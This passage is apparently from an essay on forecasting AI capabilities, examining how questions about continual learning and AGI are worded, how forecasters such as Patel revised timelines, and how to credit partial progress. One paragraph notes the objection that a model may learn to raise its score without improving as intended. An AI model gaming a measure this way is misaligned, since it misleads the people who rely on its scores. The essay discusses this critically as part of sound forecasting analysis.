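Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* uses nearly the opposite definition. The breakthrough must make models better at learning from context and must come from a new idea rather than more scaling. Developers often keep their methods secret, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether an improvement came from a new idea or from scaling. A new way of using long contexts could resolve this question as yes and the questions about weights as no.

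| Proposal | Main weakness | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Newman's software requests | The remaining requests get harder as AI improves | None given |
| Cotra's Slay the Spire 2 task | No fixed time for learning | About 20% by the end of 2026 |
| Cotra's self-sufficient AI | Nobody can test it directly | Over 50% by early 2036 |
| Manifold, weights by 2028 | The updates need not make the model much better at anything | 57% in May 2026 |
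| Manifold, weights by 2027 | Two different deadlines | 25% in March 2026 |
| Manifold, major breakthrough | "Major" is a matter of opinion | 40% in October 2025 |

The Manifold figures deserve little weight, since each of these questions attracted only a handful of traders.

### Narrow tests and broad ones

Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* includes both easily judged questions and vaguer ones. One is whether the top score on FrontierMath Tier 4 will reach 80 percent on a named leaderboard, which anyone can look up. Another is whether there will be "a significant advance in continual learning". To qualify, a model should remember facts and skills over a long period "like a human" and avoid the glaring memory errors of the agents in the AI Village, a public experiment with long-running agents. Traders discussed a benchmark that reports rewards, gains and costs, and one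 asked how high or low these would have to be, which the rules didn't specify.

The broad question is closer to what forecasters care about, but its answer depends on one person's opinion. The narrow question can be settled in a minute but may measure the wrong thing. Epoch AI's example is GDPval, OpenAI's expensive and carefully made test of realistic work tasks. Models matched the human experts soon after its release, while the models' economic effects remained muted.

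Narrow wording can also cause a correct prediction to be scored as wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes people who correctly foresee an event but lose their bets because of details in the wording. One of the blog's readers regretted that a 2025 question about AI and a Starbucks order was annulled, and concluded that the hardest part of forecasting is asking the right question.

A narrow test is more useful when systems that lack the ability would rarely pass it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a system can learn on the job, and that a system with this ability would pass a certain test 90 percent of the time. If a system without it would pass 60 percent of the time, a pass should raise the forecaster's estimate only to 60 percent. If a system without it would pass only 20 percent of the time, the estimate should rise to 82 percent. The erased copy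 and the private changes of preference make the video-editor trial slower and more expensive, but they are meant to reduce the chance that a system would pass without learning on the job.

A forecaster can use both kinds of question by stating the broad claim, choosing several narrow tests in different fields, and saying in advance how far each result would move the forecast. Someone who doubts the claim should help choose the tests, because they have more reason to look for ways an AI system could pass without having the ability. In 2025, for instance, Douglas and Patel could have agreed on three jobs and a pass mark.

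## Whether partial progress counts

If an AI editor learned half as much as a person in six months, it would fail the video-editor trial, but it would still surprise anyone who had expected it to learn nothing. How much a partial success like this should change a forecast depends partly on how the forecaster expects the ability to develop.

### A breakthrough or a slow improvement

An ability can come from a discovery with a clear date, such as the 2017 transformer paper, or it can improve a little with each release until people take it for granted and nobody can say which release was decisive.

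Patel expects continual learning to arrive slowly. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that he didn't expect OpenAI to announce a complete solution in a livestream. Companies have an incentive to release whatever they have, so he expected plenty of warning. In December, Patel compared continual learning with in-context learning. OpenAI called its GPT-3 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* because the model was so good at picking up a task from a few examples. But GPT-3 didn't "solve" in-context learning, and models can still get better at understanding long contexts. He predicted that in 2026 companies would probably release something they called continual learning, and that it would count as progress.

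Kokotajlo also describes gradual progress, from weekly to daily fine-tuning. It starts as a "janky" solution in early 2027, and better methods replace it around the middle of the year. Cursor's five-hour cycle is already faster, so someone judging by frequency alone could say that the daily stage has come early, but it hasn't begun if it requires a leading general model to learn this way.

A reader of Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, concluded that people can identify AGI's arrival only in hindsight. Zvi, though, writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that AI's self-improvement won't start at "8:52am on a Tuesday", but that there will be a point by which it has clearly begun. A forecaster can handle this ambiguity by giving two dates, one for the first credible claim that an ability exists and one for when informed people stop disputing it.

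Slow improvement can still have sudden effects. Patel argues that the most capable people contribute a disproportionate share of the value of knowledge work. A model could surpass the average worker with little visible economic effect, then have a sudden, very large one when it matches the best.

### The charge of moving goalposts

Patel admits that sceptics are often fairly criticised for thinking of a new test whenever AI passes one, but he defends some of these changes because AI has had less economic effect than he expected. He had thought a model as good as Gemini 3 would automate half of knowledge work. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and in December 2025 he put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude lower. He concluded that his old definition of AGI had been too narrow.

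This reply is good when the forecaster said in advance what effects passing the test should have. A firm whose top scorers on a hiring exam can't do the work should change the exam. The reply is weaker if the forecaster chooses the expected effect afterwards, because some hoped-for effect will always be missing.

Patel's version is hard to disprove. He expects to say in 2030 that AGI still needs "X, Y, and Z", but he doesn't name them, so progress on any particular ability can't prove him wrong. Automating 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs would prove him wrong, but that is his definition of AGI, so the evidence would come too late to be a warning. He also dismisses slow adoption as an explanation for low revenue. If slow adoption explains even part of the shortfall, he will wrongly attribute delayed effects to missing abilities.

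His record of past bottlenecks doesn't settle the matter either. By his count, models have overcome three, and each time another gap remained. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to extrapolate from a short run of outcomes, would put the chance of a further gap after the next one at 80 percent ((3 + 1) / (3 + 2)). But the record would look the same whether one gap remained or twenty, because until AGI arrives, every gap that closes must leave another one open.

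### What happened to earlier claims

Three abilities once described as missing have since largely appeared: reasoning, solving unfamiliar problems, and connecting ideas from different fields to make discoveries.

Hassabis listed reasoning as a missing capability in January 2025, but its appearance did not shorten Patel's timeline. In the essay where Patel said the latest models could reason, he also lengthened his timeline and treated continual learning as the main obstacle.

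Chollet had said that rapid improvement on unfamiliar games would be real progress towards AGI, and that improvement came within months. ARC Prize accepted it as meaningful but gave no date for AGI, so its assessment doesn't show whether anyone changed their forecast.

The third ability did coincide with a large change in Patel's forecast. He had once asked Amodei why models with such broad knowledge weren't connecting ideas across fields to make discoveries. In November 2026, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that they were now doing so in mathematics on a huge scale. Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expected it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. By superintelligence he meant AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, a higher standard than the AGI he had forecast in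 December 2025.

Continual learning had not appeared in the meantime. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel said that GPT-6 still "can't be my video editor". In December 2025 he had called a route to AGI through automated research "super implausible". He now expects AI that is good at machine-learning research to compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year, and to produce systems with general human abilities. Kokotajlo had told him something similar in June 2025. Someone who watched only for continual learning, the signpost Patel had proposed, would have missed the reasons for the biggest change in his forecast.

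Other forecasters changed their forecasts at about the same time because of an estimate by METR. After spending three months inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi quotes Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, as moving his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo moved his date for an intelligence explosion back to 2027.

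Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued for much longer timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that he and Lifland differ mainly over how much benchmarks reveal about real progress, so he can expect high scores and still give a late date. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

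### The Metaculus forecast

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, combines about 1,800 people's predictions of when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI. For a year, the median date moved later, even as models reached high scores on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 |
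| June 2026 | June 2028 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 |

The drift seems strange given the record of shorter-range forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions covering 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone, himself included, had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most.

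Much of the drift could come from time passing without a qualifying system. In August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) gave a 25 percent chance of arrival before January 9, 2026, 50 percent before April 19, 2027 and 75 percent before June 5, 2030. Suppose January 2026 passed without a qualifying system and nobody changed their mind about anything else. The first 25 percent of the probability would be gone, and the new median would be the date before which forecasters had given a 62.5 percent chance of arrival. If the probability was spread evenly between April 2027 and June 2030, that date was in November 2028. The actual median in June 2026 was earlier, at June 23, 2028. The community may therefore have become slightly more optimistic about the years ahead, even though its median moved back by 14 months.

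The wording of the Metaculus question may also keep the forecast date later than the abilities would suggest. When the median on Metaculus was October 2025, someone opened a betting market called *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* One trader bet on "no" because the Metaculus question required a "unified system" and included the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised, tested* defines "unified" as one system that can handle many problems, not a collection of specialised ones. A developer whose model could meet the conditions might have no reason to test it on the game, although the rules would also accept a confident and credible statement from the developer. The wording can't explain the change from one year to the next unless more forecasters began reading it closely.

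By October 2026 the median was back to September 3, 2027, and a quarter of the probability was on dates before September 23, 2026, which had already passed. Some of those predictions had probably not been updated. But the rules use the date when developers first described the system publicly, even if judges decide later that it qualified, so a forecaster could reasonably think that weakly general AI had already arrived without being confirmed.

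The separate median for a stronger "general AI system" was July 2032 as of February 2025, and had moved up to November 2030 by October 2026. The medians fell during the autumn when Astra was released and AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Those events may have caused the drop, but we can't tell from the figures alone.

### When scale makes up for the gap

Some forecasters think size, speed and numbers can make up for missing abilities. If so, a milestone might stop mattering even if AI never meets it.

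Mathematics provides the best example. Patel quotes Toby Ord's view that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. But thousands of agents, and the staff who directed them, supplied some of what a single model lacked. The example shows that AI can do part of a mathematician's job without the ability, but not that it could do the whole job without it.

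Patel thinks AI research is even better suited to this approach than mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject as well as prove conjectures, while AI companies mainly want models that train more efficiently or perform better, and they can measure both. He also cites Sholto Douglas's argument that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas. That may be true, but it is much easier to identify the right ideas in hindsight.

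Cindy Wu, a critic Patel answers, objects that finding a good measure is most of the work, because a model may learn to raise its score without improving in the way people intended. Patel suggests measures that would be hard to cheat, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. These would help researchers recognise a better learner, but not necessarily come up with one. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also had trouble judging what their own experiments showed.

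Lambert predicted in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (October 2026) that within a few years models will be superhuman at engineering for large groups of processors. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, scale will speed up research but leave gaps that need a new idea.

Scale could make a milestone irrelevant in two ways. AI might do a job without the missing ability, for example by training in advance on so many workplaces that it rarely needs to learn about a new one. Or large numbers of automated researchers might discover how to give AI the missing ability, which would then appear only after AI research had been automated. Patel's new forecast depends on the second possibility.

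The video-editor trial could test whether AI needs to learn on the job. If the copy of the AI whose history the organisers erase does as well as the experienced human editors, AI doesn't need to learn on that job. On current evidence, scale works best where a program can check the result and many copies can try at once. Neither is true of the work Patel's video editor does, and AI still can't replace him.

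### Rules for crediting partial progress

Forecasters should name the intermediate stages before any of them arrives. Erdil did this in his debate with Kokotajlo. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If both happen, he can't later dismiss them as unexpected, and they shouldn't move his 2040 date much, because he had already allowed for them.

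Surprises are what should move a forecast. For continual learning, a forecaster at the start of 2027 might write down these stages, with illustrative dates:

| Stage | Expected by the end of |
|---|---|
| A general assistant reliably needs each correction only once | 2028 |
| After a month in a job, it does new tasks clearly better than a copy with its history erased | 2030 |
| After six months, it has learned the job as well as a person would | 2034 |

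Suppose the assistant reaches the first stage at the end of 2027, after one year instead of two. If the remaining six years also took half as long, it would reach the last stage at the end of 2030. Early stages are often easier, so the forecaster might move the date only halfway, to 2032. If the assistant reached the first stage late, the date should likewise move later. A product that a company calls "continual learning" doesn't count as progress unless it reaches one of the stages.

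The forecaster should also write down what effects they expect each stage to have, and by when. If the effects don't follow, the forecaster can fairly add another missing ability, provided they name it before the next results come in and keep the old prediction on record. Planned Obsolescence recommends defining an extreme capability by the consequences that made it worth forecasting.

Finally, the list should include an event that would make the milestone irrelevant. For Patel, that could have been an AI that matched the best human researchers but still could not learn his editor's job. If he had written this down in 2025, readers would have known to watch AI research as well as continual learning.
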